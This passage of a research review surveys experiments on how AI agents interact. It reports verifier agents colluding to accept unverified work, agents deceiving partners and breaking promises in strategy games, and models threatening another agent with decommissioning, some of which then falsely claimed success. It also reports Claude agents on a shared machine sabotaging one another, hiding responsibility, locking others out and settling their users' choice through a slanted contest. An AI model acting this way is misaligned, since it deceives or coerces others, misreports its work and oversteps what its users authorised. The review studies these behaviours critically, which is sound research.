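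Cahyono called an episode collusive if both agents accepted anyway, and saved each pair's history after the second such episode. The pair then resumed from that point several times, under different conditions, so any comparison between conditions started from the same history. There were 15 histories for each of three models. In 36 of the 45, collusion began without an explicit agreement.

In the table, an agent that doesn't remember has had its memory wiped, which is equivalent to replacing it with a new agent. Each percentage is the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

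| Model | Reward | Both remember | One remembers | Neither remembers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | Continues | 78% | 33% | 12% |
| GPT-6-Luna | Stops | 78% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Continues | 100% | 79% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Stops | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Continues | 97% | 49% | 16% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Stops | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Ending the reward made almost no difference to collusion while both agents remembered their past. The agents in the table were not told that the reward had ended. When Cahyono told them, collusion continued in 56% of episodes for GPT-6-Luna, 100% for DeepSeek and 97% for Gemini. Collusion stopped entirely when there was no reward and neither agent remembered its past.

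A continuing reward can also restart collusion between agents with no shared history. DeepSeek agents in this position colluded in 79% of episodes while the reward was available, so wiping their memories would do little to stop collusion unless the reward also ended. Shared history mattered much more for GPT-6-Luna and Gemini. With these models, the old arrangement returned more often when one agent remembered it than when both agents were new.

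When one agent was replaced and the reward stopped, the remaining agent still accepted unverified work in 73% (GPT-6-Luna), 99% (DeepSeek) and 56% (Gemini) of its verdicts. The middle column shows zeros because the new agent always rejected, so no episode counted as collusive. Telling GPT-6-Luna that it had a new partner didn't change its behavior, so it evidently wasn't acting out of loyalty to the old partner or fear of it. Cahyono concludes that the agents had learned to treat a summary as sufficient evidence, whoever wrote it.

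Deducting 10 points for each unverified acceptance, without explanation, reduced collusion from 83% to 66% in one model, but only from 100% to 98% in another and not at all in a third, where it stayed at 100%. The deduction may have been too small. If it was taken from the 10-point reward, an agent that accepted correct work without verifying it would break even, the same as if it had rejected the work. Adding a message that named the violation reduced collusion to 19% for GPT-6-Luna, but only to 82% for DeepSeek and 86% for Gemini.

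Neither agent in this game could profit by betraying its partner, since rejecting correct work earns no points. The arrangement therefore needed no enforcement, unlike a price floor. Cahyono also tried two market games, but new agents did not reliably compete in them, so it was impossible to tell whether collusion had persisted or was just the agents' default behavior. The results apply more directly to agents that check each other's work than to rival sellers.

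### Telling quiet coordination from enforcement

The trained pairs in Tran and Yu's experiment charged the same prices whether or not either firm would punish cheating, so prices alone cannot show whether sellers are coordinating quietly or one of them is enforcing an agreement.

According to *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026), a genuine punishment scheme responds to departures from the agreed path, depends on what the particular opponent does, and makes cheating unprofitable. In the paper, Q-learning programs, which learn to set prices by trial and error, started price wars after a rival raised its price as well as after a rival cut it. Human cartels are not known to punish a member for charging more, so checking how a program responds to a price rise helps distinguish punishment from a general reaction to change.

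Agents' messages can reveal coercion that is not visible in their prices, as Opus 4.8's email to Eastport did. But it is impossible to tell from the email alone whether the threat was needed or whether Opus 4.8 would have carried it out.

The methods used by Tran and Yu and Cahyono could settle both points in a simulated market such as the arena. An experimenter could copy a run just after a threatening email arrives, delete the email from one copy, and compare the recipient's next prices. If the recipient raises its price in both copies, the threat made no difference. In another copy, the experimenter could force the recipient to keep undercutting and see whether the sender starts the price war it threatened.

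## Experiments on how agents respond to threats, offers and betrayal

Tran and Yu forced a seller to cut its price and measured how its rival reacted. Other researchers have put agents into conquest games, group hunts and simulated crises, where they also have to respond to offers of help, broken promises and explicit threats.

### Deals in a conquest game

In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) designed a simplified version of the board game Risk in which players need allies but only one can win. Four players hold troops on a map of 12 territories, ten of which form four regions. Each player's secret objective is to control two regions at opposite corners of the map, and the first to do so wins. Players can see only the territories they hold or border.

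On its turn, a player places new troops. It can then attack neighbors, move troops and open a private conversation of up to eight messages with one opponent. The rules do not enforce agreements, so the only consequence of breaking one is how the other players react.

A player can also support an opponent with a side payment of up to two troops a turn, placed on the opponent's territory. The giver loses little, because these troops cannot go on its own territory and disappear if unused, but they do strengthen a rival. They also arrive immediately, so the recipient can accept them and then attack the giver.

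The agents ran on six models, ranging from GPT-4.1 Mini to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their deals contained 2.25 promises on average. Agents promised not to attack each other, to attack a third player together, to share information about hidden parts of the map, or to send support. They kept about 70% of these promises. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 78%, even though it deceived its partner about its aims in 31% of negotiations, compared with 20% for the average agent.

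Forty people also played a total of 82 games, each against three agents, and kept 65% of their promises. They were significantly less reliable than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the gap between people and the average agent is small enough that it could be due to chance. O'Neill and colleagues nevertheless describe people as significantly less reliable than the agents. The agents' instructions may also have encouraged them to break promises, since the researchers told them that deals were non-binding and "may change over time".

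In one game, the player Yellow allied with both Blue and Green, then persuaded Blue to attack Green. Blue later betrayed Yellow. Instead of retaliating, Yellow pretended to forgive Blue and renewed the alliance. The truce would have seemed sincere to anyone reading only the messages, but Yellow gained Blue's support and then betrayed Blue to win the game.

### Whether support and deception won games

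O'Neill and colleagues replayed 162 starting positions while changing the instructions or abilities of one agent. The other three players stayed the same.

| Change to one agent | Games it won | Promises it kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 70.6% |
| Could not negotiate | 12.3% | Made none |
| Told to keep to one partner | 16.7% | 77.0% |
| Told to propose deals in its own favor | 30.9% | 63.9% |
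| Told to seek support | 30.9% | 69.6% |
| Told to deceive when necessary | 32.7% | 62.2% |

The results for the agent that sought support come closest to measuring the effect of payments. Its deals contained an average of 0.56 promises of support from opponents, up from 0.29, and it won more often. But it also bargained harder, with the share of its deals that closed without a counteroffer falling from 69% to 55%. An agent told only to bargain for better terms won just as many games, so the extra troops may have mattered less than the tougher bargaining. O'Neill and colleagues also counted promises of support in this comparison, not troops delivered.

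Deception also improved results, so the other players' reactions were not severe enough to cancel the gain. They may not have noticed the deception, because most of the map was hidden from them. O'Neill and colleagues did not label threats or acts of retaliation, so their figures cannot show whether this explains the result. The statistical evidence for the three improvements is also modest. With three tests, a common correction lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017, and only the result for deception comes close to meeting it.

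The agent deceived others in 7% of negotiations when it kept to one partner, compared with 21% when it did not. This fits the theory that repeated dealings support cooperation. However, its instructions were to return to the same ally every turn "regardless of circumstances", so it may have been following orders.

O'Neill and colleagues cite the negotiation games that Abdelnabi and colleagues introduced in 2023 as early evidence that models are sensitive to prompts and to other agents' behavior.

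### Promises that the whole group can hear

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) describes a game in which agents decide how much to contribute to their group. They cooperated 59% of the time without messages and 92% of the time when they could send public ones. With only private messages, which cannot reassure players who don't receive them, the average was 70%. Gemini cooperated less with private messages (31.5%) than with none (55.5%). Qwen cooperated only 62% of the time even with every channel open, and it lied to the others while defecting.

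The board game Diplomacy gives a model many chances to break promises. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) tracked the promises of one player, France, over eight games per model. Kimi K2 broke the largest share and Gemini 2.5 Flash the smallest. The most commonly broken promises were those to support another player or join an attack.

*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) examines how tactics such as compliments and reassurance relate to success in the game. Counts of compliments and rates of betrayal do not show how players respond to being betrayed.

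### Betrayal in a stag hunt

*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) tested agents with a stag hunt, a game in which each of four agents chooses to hunt stag or hare. If all four hunt stag, each earns 10 points. An agent that hunts hare earns 3 points whatever the others do, and one that hunts stag while anyone else hunts hare earns nothing. Hunting stag therefore gives the higher expected score only if the chance that all the others will do so is above 30%.

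Each trial had five rounds, and before each round every agent broadcast a single word. All four agents hunted stag together in 77% of rounds. El Mir and colleagues then replaced one agent with a script that always broadcast "stag" but hunted hare. The other agents hunted stag 98% of the time in the first round and 43% in the second.

The models differed sharply in whether they ever hunted stag again after the first betrayal. The table shows how often each model hunted hare in every later round. The four-player figures combine three line-ups of models.

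| Model | Gave up for good, four players | Gave up for good, six players |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x22B | 45 of 45 trials | 17 of 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34 of 34 | 15 of 17 |
| GPT-4o | 27 of 27 | 5 of 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17 of 17 | 8 of 14 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11 of 44 | 0 of 18 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3 of 13 | 1 of 18 |

GPT-4o's four-player figure overstates how much the model reacted to betrayal, because it hunted hare from the first round in 12 of the 27 trials.

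In the original line-up, Mixtral and DeepSeek earned 2.42 points a round, while Qwen and Llama earned 0.45. One player always betrayed the group, so the others could score only by hunting hare. The scores therefore imply that the first pair hunted hare in about 81% of rounds and the second pair in 15%. After four failed hunts, Qwen still reasoned that the cooperative words "might indicate a growing trust among the players."

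Giving up was sensible here, but it was not retaliation, because the betrayer earned 3 points whether or not the others hunted stag. The experiment shows which models stop cooperating with a group after a betrayal, but it doesn't test whether any would give up points to punish the betrayer. The betrayer also followed a script, so no response could have changed its behavior.

Permanent distrust looks worse in another version, in which the betrayer hunted hare only half the time. The other three agents would have averaged 5 points a round if they had always hunted stag, but they averaged 2.37, less than the 3 points guaranteed by hunting hare. The whole group hunted stag together in only 12% of rounds, because the hunt failed for everyone if a single agent had given up on stag. The persistent models would have earned more by switching to hares. The unforgiving models earned 2.6 times as much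 as the persistent ones, and had little reason to hunt stag again unless the others did too.

These differences changed with the experimental conditions. GPT-4o and Claude gave up less often in the larger group. When El Mir and colleagues hid some messages without telling the agents, the difference between models disappeared and cooperation stayed high. Cooperation collapsed when they told the agents that some messages were hidden. El Mir and colleagues suggest that the agents worried about players whose messages they could not see. But the prompt that disclosed the restriction also included the question "Is it safe to cooperate?", which may have caused that worry.

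Most of the six models date from 2024, and older models behaved differently. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes 100-round games in which Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were especially forgiving toward opponents that rarely defected.

### Missed lies and simultaneous defection

In the stag hunt, every agent could see who had lied, but in other settings agents often have to work this out. Anthropic tested how well Claude models do so. A listener agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as choosing a route, using only the reports of four scripted scouts. The reports partly overlapped, so the listener could identify the one scout that lied by comparing them. Anthropic never warned the listener that a scout might be unreliable. As the lies became more frequent, Claude Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while accuracy for the Sonnet models fell to 62%. An agent that seems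 to forgive a lie may therefore have simply failed to notice it.

Sometimes all the agents defect at once, as Anthropic's did in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. With the usual payoffs, two players who did this would each drop from 3 points a round to 1. An agent that knew its partner would make the same choice would have done better to cooperate.

Because all the agents defected together, the game shows little about how an agent responds when a partner betrays it. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to act less alike, since they will have different histories and will not all be Claude models.

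### Scripted threats in a shared fishery

Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025), in *The Subtle Art of Defection*, studied what one uncooperative agent does to a group that shares a resource, such as a fishery. Four agents talked in each of up to 12 rounds and then decided how much to take. One of them followed one of six strategies:

- Greedy exploitation means taking more than a fair share, often behind polite language.
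- Strategic deception means making cooperative promises while planning to break them.
- Threat means using direct or conditional threats to make others give up resources or accept worse terms.
- Punishment means harming agents that break rules or compete, even at a cost to oneself.
- First-mover advantage means acting early so that the others have to accept what is left.
- Panic buying means defecting for fear that others will do so first.

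Before each game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated five plans for the uncooperative agent, specifying what it would take and what its messages would convey in each round. The software discarded plans that did not fit the strategy and scored the rest on fidelity to the strategy, expected gain, persuasiveness and how hard they would be to detect. It put the best plan into the agent's instructions and adjusted it as the game went on. The results therefore show how these strategies can affect a group, but not how often agents would choose them on their own.

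Groups of GPT-5-mini agents lasted all 12 rounds when everyone cooperated, but only 6.0 rounds on average when one agent followed a script. For GPT-4.1-mini, survival fell from 12 rounds to 5.2. Without a scripted agent, Llama-3.3-70B groups lasted eight rounds and Mistral-7B groups lasted one, so Kulshreshtha and colleagues' claim that cooperative groups were perfectly stable holds only for the two GPT models.

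The threatening agent announced that it would catch 25 units a month and would "deplete ALL the resources and leave nothing for anyone" if anyone opposed it. By comparison, cooperative GPT agents took an average of 10 units each. In the fishery, the group's health score, which combines survival, income, equality and restraint, fell from 100 to 20.

That fall does not measure the effect of the threat, because the agent took its 25 units whether or not anyone opposed it. An agent that took as much without making threats would have done much of the same damage. A sample greedy plan also took 25 units a round, and groups with greedy agents collapsed sooner than groups with threatening ones. The threatened agents may have cut their own catches to save the stock, which would be a form of compliance, or the plans may have differed in other ways. Running the same plan without the threat would separate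 these two explanations.

Punishment did less damage than the other strategies because it began only after an agent took too much. In a sample plan, the agent warns that if anyone takes more than 8 units, it will take 40 in every later round. This resembles a grim trigger, but the penalty would also ruin agents that stayed within the limit. The 8-unit limit was also below the 10 units that cooperative GPT agents averaged without exhausting the stock, so a harmless catch could have triggered the punishment.

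### Threats in simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear states in 21 simulated crises. Both leaders moved at the same time. On each turn, a leader publicly signaled its intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the signal. Actions ranged from complete surrender to full-scale nuclear war.

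Payne counted 285 conditional threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that". The opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 77 of them (27%), and either held steady or escalated after the other 208. Payne claims in the study's summary that threats more often provoked counter-escalation than compliance, but the count does not establish this because it groups opponents that escalated with those that held steady.

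Even the 27% is hard to interpret without knowing how often leaders backed down when nobody had threatened them. A leader is also more likely to make threats when its opponent is already advancing, and such an opponent may be unusually hard to stop. The threats could therefore have helped, done nothing or made matters worse.

GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 threats and often failed to act on them. In one crisis, it warned Claude of "appropriate measures" when Claude was already using nuclear weapons and GPT-5.2's own forces were only signaling. Claude privately took this as a sign of weakness. Claude made only 34 threats, and its actions matched them more closely. Even so, opponents de-escalated after 29% of Claude's threats, compared with 27% of GPT-5.2's. Because Claude made so few threats, the true difference could easily be ten points in either direction.

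Actually using tactical nuclear weapons did not work better. Opponents de-escalated after 14% of such attacks by one of Payne's counts and 18% by another.

Leaders sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none chose any of the eight options for making a concession. The rules gave them little reason to concede. Every game ended with a winner, even after full-scale nuclear war, so a leader could hope to win a war that would have ruined a real country. Two sellers facing a price war have more to gain from settling, at least if they care about income rather than rank.

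GPT-5.2 behaved differently in games with a deadline. Against other models, it lost all four games without one but won six of the eight with a fixed last turn. In one of those wins, it used nuclear weapons on the last turn, reasoning that there was "no future turn to recover." This resembles the last-day problem in repeated games. The scenarios with deadlines also had different stories and stakes, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. Opponents that had learned to dismiss GPT-5.2's warnings were badly prepared for the change. Gemini called one warning a bluff just before GPT-5.2 launched a major nuclear attack.

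Payne also built accidents into the simulation. Occasionally, the software replaced a leader's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that leader. This happened at least once in 18 of the 21 games. In the instructions, Payne invited the leaders to consider disclosing such accidents, but none told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended. Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate aggression. Sellers could also mistake a rival's lapse for aggression, and a short explanation from the rival might prevent a price war.

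*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that Payne ran every simulation in English, so the models might show more or less restraint in other languages. Payne also describes an earlier study with Baptiste Alloui-Cros of nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against defectors, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this badly hurt their results. GPT-5.2's restraint in the open-ended crises fits that pattern, but its conduct near deadlines does not.

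The studies differ in who came up with the threat or offer, which affects how much each can reveal about agents' own choices.

| Study | Did agents come up with it themselves? | Did they carry it out? | Did it change others' behavior? |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Neill and colleagues: deals and offers of support | Yes, although some instructions encouraged particular tactics | They kept about 70% of promises | Agents told to seek support won more often, but they also bargained harder |
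| *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*: messages to the group | Yes | Mostly, but Qwen often lied | Public messages raised cooperation from 59% to 92% |
| *Democratizing Diplomacy*: promises to other players | Yes | It varied by model and type of promise | Betrayal rates do not show this |
| El Mir and colleagues: a false promise to hunt stag | No, a fixed script made it | Never in the main version | Cooperation fell from 98% to 43% after the first betrayal |
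| Anthropic: messages in a prisoner's dilemma | Yes, but Anthropic reports no threats or offers | All the agents defected together | Unknown |
| Kulshreshtha and colleagues: a threat to empty the fishery | No, the researchers scripted it | The agent took its 25 units; whether it punished resistance is unclear | The group did much worse, but overfishing may explain this |
| Payne: conditional nuclear threats | The models worded them, in a game that required a public signal each turn | GPT-5.2 often did not; Claude did so more reliably | Opponents de-escalated after 27%, with no comparison to show the threats' effect |

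## Evidence from realistic work: shared computers, chains of command and real trading

An agent in a conquest game or a simulated nuclear crisis has opponents from the start. Conflict between agents at work is more likely to come from clashing instructions that people have given them. Anthropic staged such a conflict in an experiment published in August 2026. It says a behavior it had seen in real deployment inspired the test, but does not describe that behavior.

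### Three agents and one program

Anthropic gave three copies of the same Claude model access to a shared machine that held a web service's Python backend, the part that runs on a server. It told each copy to rewrite the backend in a different language. At first, none of the copies knew that the others existed. Each episode lasted four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model.

The three goals were incompatible, so an agent that installed its own version undid another's work without meaning harm. Every model Anthropic tested soon assumed the interference was deliberate. The agents then sabotaged one another's work and access with growing aggression, sometimes hiding who was responsible.

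The first agents to retaliate were therefore responding to harm that nobody had intended, much as the leaders in Payne's crises treated accidents as attacks. Agents can do each other a lot of damage by accident. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents sharing a system with limited capacity submitted jobs so often that, in one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. An agent whose jobs kept failing could easily have suspected sabotage.

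The later reprisals were responses to real sabotage, so most of the conflict was retaliation. Anthropic reports no threats beforehand. One likely reason is that an agent could end the contest at once by locking the others out of the shared machine, and a warning would have given them time to lock it out first. A seller that threatens a price war risks much less, because its rivals can't quickly force it out of the market. Hidden sabotage also doesn't work as a deterrent, because a victim that doesn't know who harmed it, or why, can't tell what to do differently.

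### How the conflicts ended

Anthropic counted a run as settled by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed to a settlement. Some runs never settled. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 were either settled by force or never settled. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours.

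The 98% figure measures how the runs ended and gives little information about the harm done before then. Mythos-class models often locked the other agents out before making peace, and in some runs the winner then reversed the lockout and agreed to a truce. In its reasoning, one Mythos Preview agent called cutting off the others "potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed this against an endless fight that would leave the service unusable. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating and can take forceful action sooner.

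In many of the truces, agents removed their sabotage and left notes with the code in which they apologized, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote, "My peers have behaved with integrity," and admitted that it had behaved badly.

Truces were much harder to keep in the July arena, where a seller could profit by breaking one. In these runs, an agent that recognized its conflict as a mix-up in its orders could hand the decision back to the people who gave them. It also helped that all three agents ran on the same model, so an agent inclined to propose a truce was dealing with two others inclined to accept it. Mythos 5 might have reached truces less often with Opus 4.6, which tended to keep escalating, but Anthropic did not mix models in these runs.

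### A contest to decide the winner

In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to settle the matter with a tournament that would measure how well the program performed in each language. The winner would take over the code. One agent working in Rust reasoned that Rust would probably win and called its proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled". It looked for measures that seemed neutral enough for the others to accept but would probably favor Rust, and in one note it warned against being seen to shop for a metric. The agents working in Go and TypeScript lost and gave up their claims.

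The losers may have done well to accept a biased test. If fighting on would leave the program unusable half the time and otherwise give each of the three agents an equal chance of winning, each would have a one in six chance, about 17%, of finishing its task. If Rust has a 60% chance of winning the tournament and the others have 20% each, all three do better than by fighting, although Rust gains far more. Choosing among safe Pareto improvements raises the same problem of unequal gains.

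The tournament also depended on the losers keeping their word, which they did by abandoning instructions from their users, who had not agreed to the contest. The choice of language belonged to the people in charge, but the agents made it among themselves, using a test that one of them had slanted. When agents call a truce and ask for a human, they leave that choice to the people in charge.

### A coworker that refuses

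Manager Coercion Bench (2026), from the research group Compassion in Machine Learning, studied a different kind of conflict. A model works at a company that sells data analysis to other businesses, and it needs another agent, Atlas, to do one of ten small tasks, such as writing up meeting notes or tidying a data file. Only Atlas can do the work, but it politely declines every time, even though it faces decommissioning if it fails to perform.

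The model can write to Atlas again, report that the task is complete, or report that it failed. When it writes, it labels the message with the amount of pressure it applied, on a nine-level scale from reframing the request to threatening Atlas's existence. The model is never asked to apply pressure. In each version of the scenario, each of six models attempted every task three times, for a total of 30 conversations per model, each up to 12 turns long.

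In the standard version, the model was a coordinator with no authority over Atlas. Grok 4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro reached the seventh rung or higher on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 leveled off near the third rung and generally went no further than reframing the task. The table gives the share of conversations in which a model threatened Atlas's existence.

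| Models | Role | Could they see the ladder? | Conversations with such a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Anthropic models | Coordinator | Yes | 1 of 60 (2%) |
| Four other models | Coordinator | Yes | 89 of 120 (74%) |
| Four other models | Coordinator | No | 109 of 240 (45%) |
| Four other models | Manager | No | 166 of 240 (69%) |

Compassion in Machine Learning says in its summary that Anthropic's models did not escalate to threats, while all the others did. The single exception came from a later repeat of the test. With only 60 conversations, the true rate of threats could plausibly be as high as about 9%, which would matter for a model managing thousands of other agents.

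Coordinators threatened Atlas in 45% of conversations even when nobody had mentioned threats. The rate was 74% when they could see a list of pressure levels ending in a threat. The list may have prompted some of the threats, but it cannot be the main cause. The models could also have finished honestly without Atlas's cooperation, by reporting that the task had failed.

The models escalated differently. GPT-5.2 went from the middle of the ladder to threats within four turns, while Grok and Gemini climbed it steadily. DeepSeek threatened Atlas with shutdown in nearly every conversation but went back to asking politely in the longer ones, which would probably have led a real subordinate to stop believing the threats.

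The benchmark measures only how readily a model sends a threatening message. Atlas always refuses, so no threat could succeed, and the model cannot shut Atlas down. Some of the messages may have been warnings rather than threats in Schelling's sense, since Atlas was at risk of decommissioning anyway.

The researchers also looked at whether models lied about the result, and only Grok and Gemini did. When they had no way to report failure, each falsely claimed success in at least 20 of 30 conversations. Giving them a way to report failure reduced this to no conversations for Grok and one for Gemini, but did not reduce the coercion.

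### Why Claude threatened rivals but not Atlas

Opus 5 attached threats of a price war to its offers in the July arena, which seems to conflict with this result. Compassion in Machine Learning tested Opus 5 only after the original study, so the best comparison is Opus 4.8, which took part in both kinds of test. In May, Opus 4.8 openly threatened other vending operators with price wars, yet it did little more than rephrase its requests to Atlas. A change between model versions therefore can't explain the contrast, at least for Opus 4.8.

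Results on one test also poorly predict results on the other. GPT-5.2 was much more coercive than Opus 4.8 on Manager Coercion Bench, but most of the recorded threats in the vending tests came from Claude models. A company that chose agents by how they treated Atlas might therefore misjudge how they would treat a competitor.

Formal authority is unlikely to explain the threats, because Opus 4.8 threatened its vending rivals without having any authority over them. Making a model the manager did raise the number of threats in three of the four non-Anthropic models, and Gemini was already threatening Atlas in most conversations.

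The goals also differed. The arena agents were competing for money, while a threat to Atlas could at best produce some meeting notes. This may explain part of the difference. But the agents on the shared computer, including Opus 4.8, attacked one another over an ordinary programming job even though they had no profit to make.

The experiment didn't test whether the Claude models were gentle because Atlas also ran on a Claude model, Haiku 4.5. The researchers varied Atlas's model for Grok and Gemini, but the Claude models never managed an Atlas from another developer. The shared-computer experiment counts against this explanation, since every agent there was sabotaging copies of itself.

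Awareness of being tested is harder to rule out. DeepSeek was the only one of the six models whose full reasoning the researchers could read. As a manager, it showed signs of recognizing a test in 10 of 30 conversations, and it tended to threaten Atlas's existence in those. As a coordinator, it showed such signs in only 4 of 30, but threatened Atlas almost as often. The Claude models may also have recognized the test and behaved better because of it. Models in the vending simulation often knew it was a simulation, but they could reasonably have thought it tested their business skills, whereas a polite coworker that refuses every request looks much more like a test of how a model treats others.

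Another possibility is that Claude models treat an agent that declines to help differently from one that gets in their way. Atlas's refusal leaves a task undone, but Atlas isn't pursuing a competing goal. By contrast, a rival's price cut takes customers from the model, and another agent's version of a program replaces the model's own. The researchers could test this by changing only Atlas's reason for refusing, so that it declines because it is helping a competing team.

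### Agents trading real goods

Anthropic and Andon Labs report no threats or bribes between agents in their accounts of real trading. The best evidence comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a week-long market in the company's San Francisco office. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each received a budget of $100. Claude agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system, with no human involvement until the employees met to exchange the goods. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

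Anthropic does not say that it searched the messages for threats, so this is weaker evidence than a count of zero would be. Even a count of zero would not rule out rare threats. If one deal in a hundred involved a threat, there would still be a 15% chance of finding none among 186 deals.

The market also gave agents little to threaten with. A seller could refuse to sell, but the buyer had more than 500 listed items to choose from. And if a seller would rather keep a snowboard than accept $30, saying so is only a warning. The agents represented Anthropic employees who had volunteered, and Anthropic says it did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial.

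Some employees asked for tough bargaining, including one who told Claude to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Items from sellers who wanted an aggressive agent sold for about $6 more, but these sellers had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After Anthropic adjusted for asking price, the difference shrank to about $1, too little to distinguish from chance. Aggressive buyers did not pay less, and aggressive sellers were not clearly more likely to sell. The employees asked for hard bargaining rather than coercion, so the result doesn't show whether threats would have been profitable.

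The choice of model mattered more. Anthropic secretly ran three more versions of the market, in which no goods changed hands. In two of them, it gave some people the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more than a Haiku agent when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65 and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

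The people with weaker agents did not seem to notice that they got worse prices. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a scale where 4 is even-handed, and people with Opus agents rated theirs at 4.05. An owner who can't tell that an agent got a poor price would probably also miss a price the agent conceded under pressure or in exchange for a favor. Complaints from owners are therefore a poor way to find threats and bribes between agents.

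### Shops with an agent in charge

Agents have also managed other agents in real shops. Before its office market, Anthropic and Andon Labs set up a small shop run by a Claude agent called Claudius. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how the companies then gave Claudius a manager, another Claude agent called Seymour Cash. Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report back.

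Cash was lenient. It approved roughly 89% of Claudius's requests to go easy on customers and denied more than 100. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic reports no threats from Cash, but Cash had little reason to make any because Claudius, unlike Atlas, generally did what it was told.

The pair could break rules together without any pressure or payment. When an employee proposed setting the price of a large onion purchase months ahead, both agents were ready to agree until another employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans onion futures. Cash then canceled the plan. Neither agent had corrected the other, possibly because both ran on the same model and had the same gaps.

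Andon Labs describes a similar chain of command at one of its vending-machine sites in 2025, where a chief executive agent supervised two operations agents for months. Neither operations agent tried to overrule the chief executive or work around it. The company used other language models to monitor the agents' messages, which gave it some chance of catching a threat. But these monitors processed only a short stretch of messages at a time, so they could have missed pressure that built up slowly. Periodic reviews of longer records provided a second check.

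The chief executive did use alarming language, writing of its "empire" and of a "nuclear" payment crisis when staff were slow to process refunds. Andon Labs saw no matching actions. It also found that such language tended to grow as agents wrote to one another, and that in extreme cases the agents stopped using their tools efficiently. A search for threatening words would pick up many of these messages, even though they demand nothing.

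Most of the manipulation of the agents came from humans. To Vima describes a vending machine in the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom that Claudius and Cash again ran. Journalists talked Claudius into giving away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation 5, and staged a boardroom coup against Cash.

Andon Labs has since moved on to larger businesses. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes a boutique where an agent called Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and vendor relations. The Associated Press' *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (2026) describes an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini and has a similar job at a café in Stockholm. Fortune (2026) reports that each of the company's shops has a lead agent, with other agents below it for purchasing, customer messages and logistics.

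Agents within one of these shops work for the same business, so they can't take sales from one another as the sellers in the July arena could. Months of calm inside a single company are therefore weak evidence of how the same agents would treat a competitor's agents.

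## What could discipline deployed agents: contracts, mediators, supervision and law

Management never intervened in the July arena, so the vending agents had to enforce their agreements themselves with price cuts, discounts and threats. A manager can settle disputes between agents within one company, but agents that represent different companies need another way to make their promises believable. Researchers have started to test several.

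### Four ways to support cooperation

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared four arrangements in games where each player gains by acting selfishly, but all of them do better if they all cooperate:

- In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A lone defector earns 3 and its partner 0.
- In the public goods game, each of three players can keep one point or put it in a shared pot. The pot grows by half and the players split it evenly, so each earns 1.5 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does.
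- In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices match, each earns that amount. If not, the cheaper seller earns its own price plus $2, and the other earns the cheaper price minus $2.
- In the trust game, an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns. Each earns 10 if the investor invests and the partner shares, and 4 if neither does.

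The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one of which reasoned before answering. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points and tried every combination of models three times.

Under repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round and could see the last three rounds. Under reputation, players changed partners every round and saw the new partner's recent record. A fuller version of the record also covered the partner's earlier partners. A mediator was a program that could move on a player's behalf, following a rule that everyone knew. A contract set payments between the players that depended on their moves. Each agent proposed a mediator or contract, and the agents voted on the proposals. A contract took effect only if every player signed it.

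The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the agents captured. At 0%, they earned as much as if everyone had defected, and at 100%, as much as if everyone had cooperated. The percentages measure earnings, not how often agents cooperated.

| Arrangement | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
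| Reputation, fuller record | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
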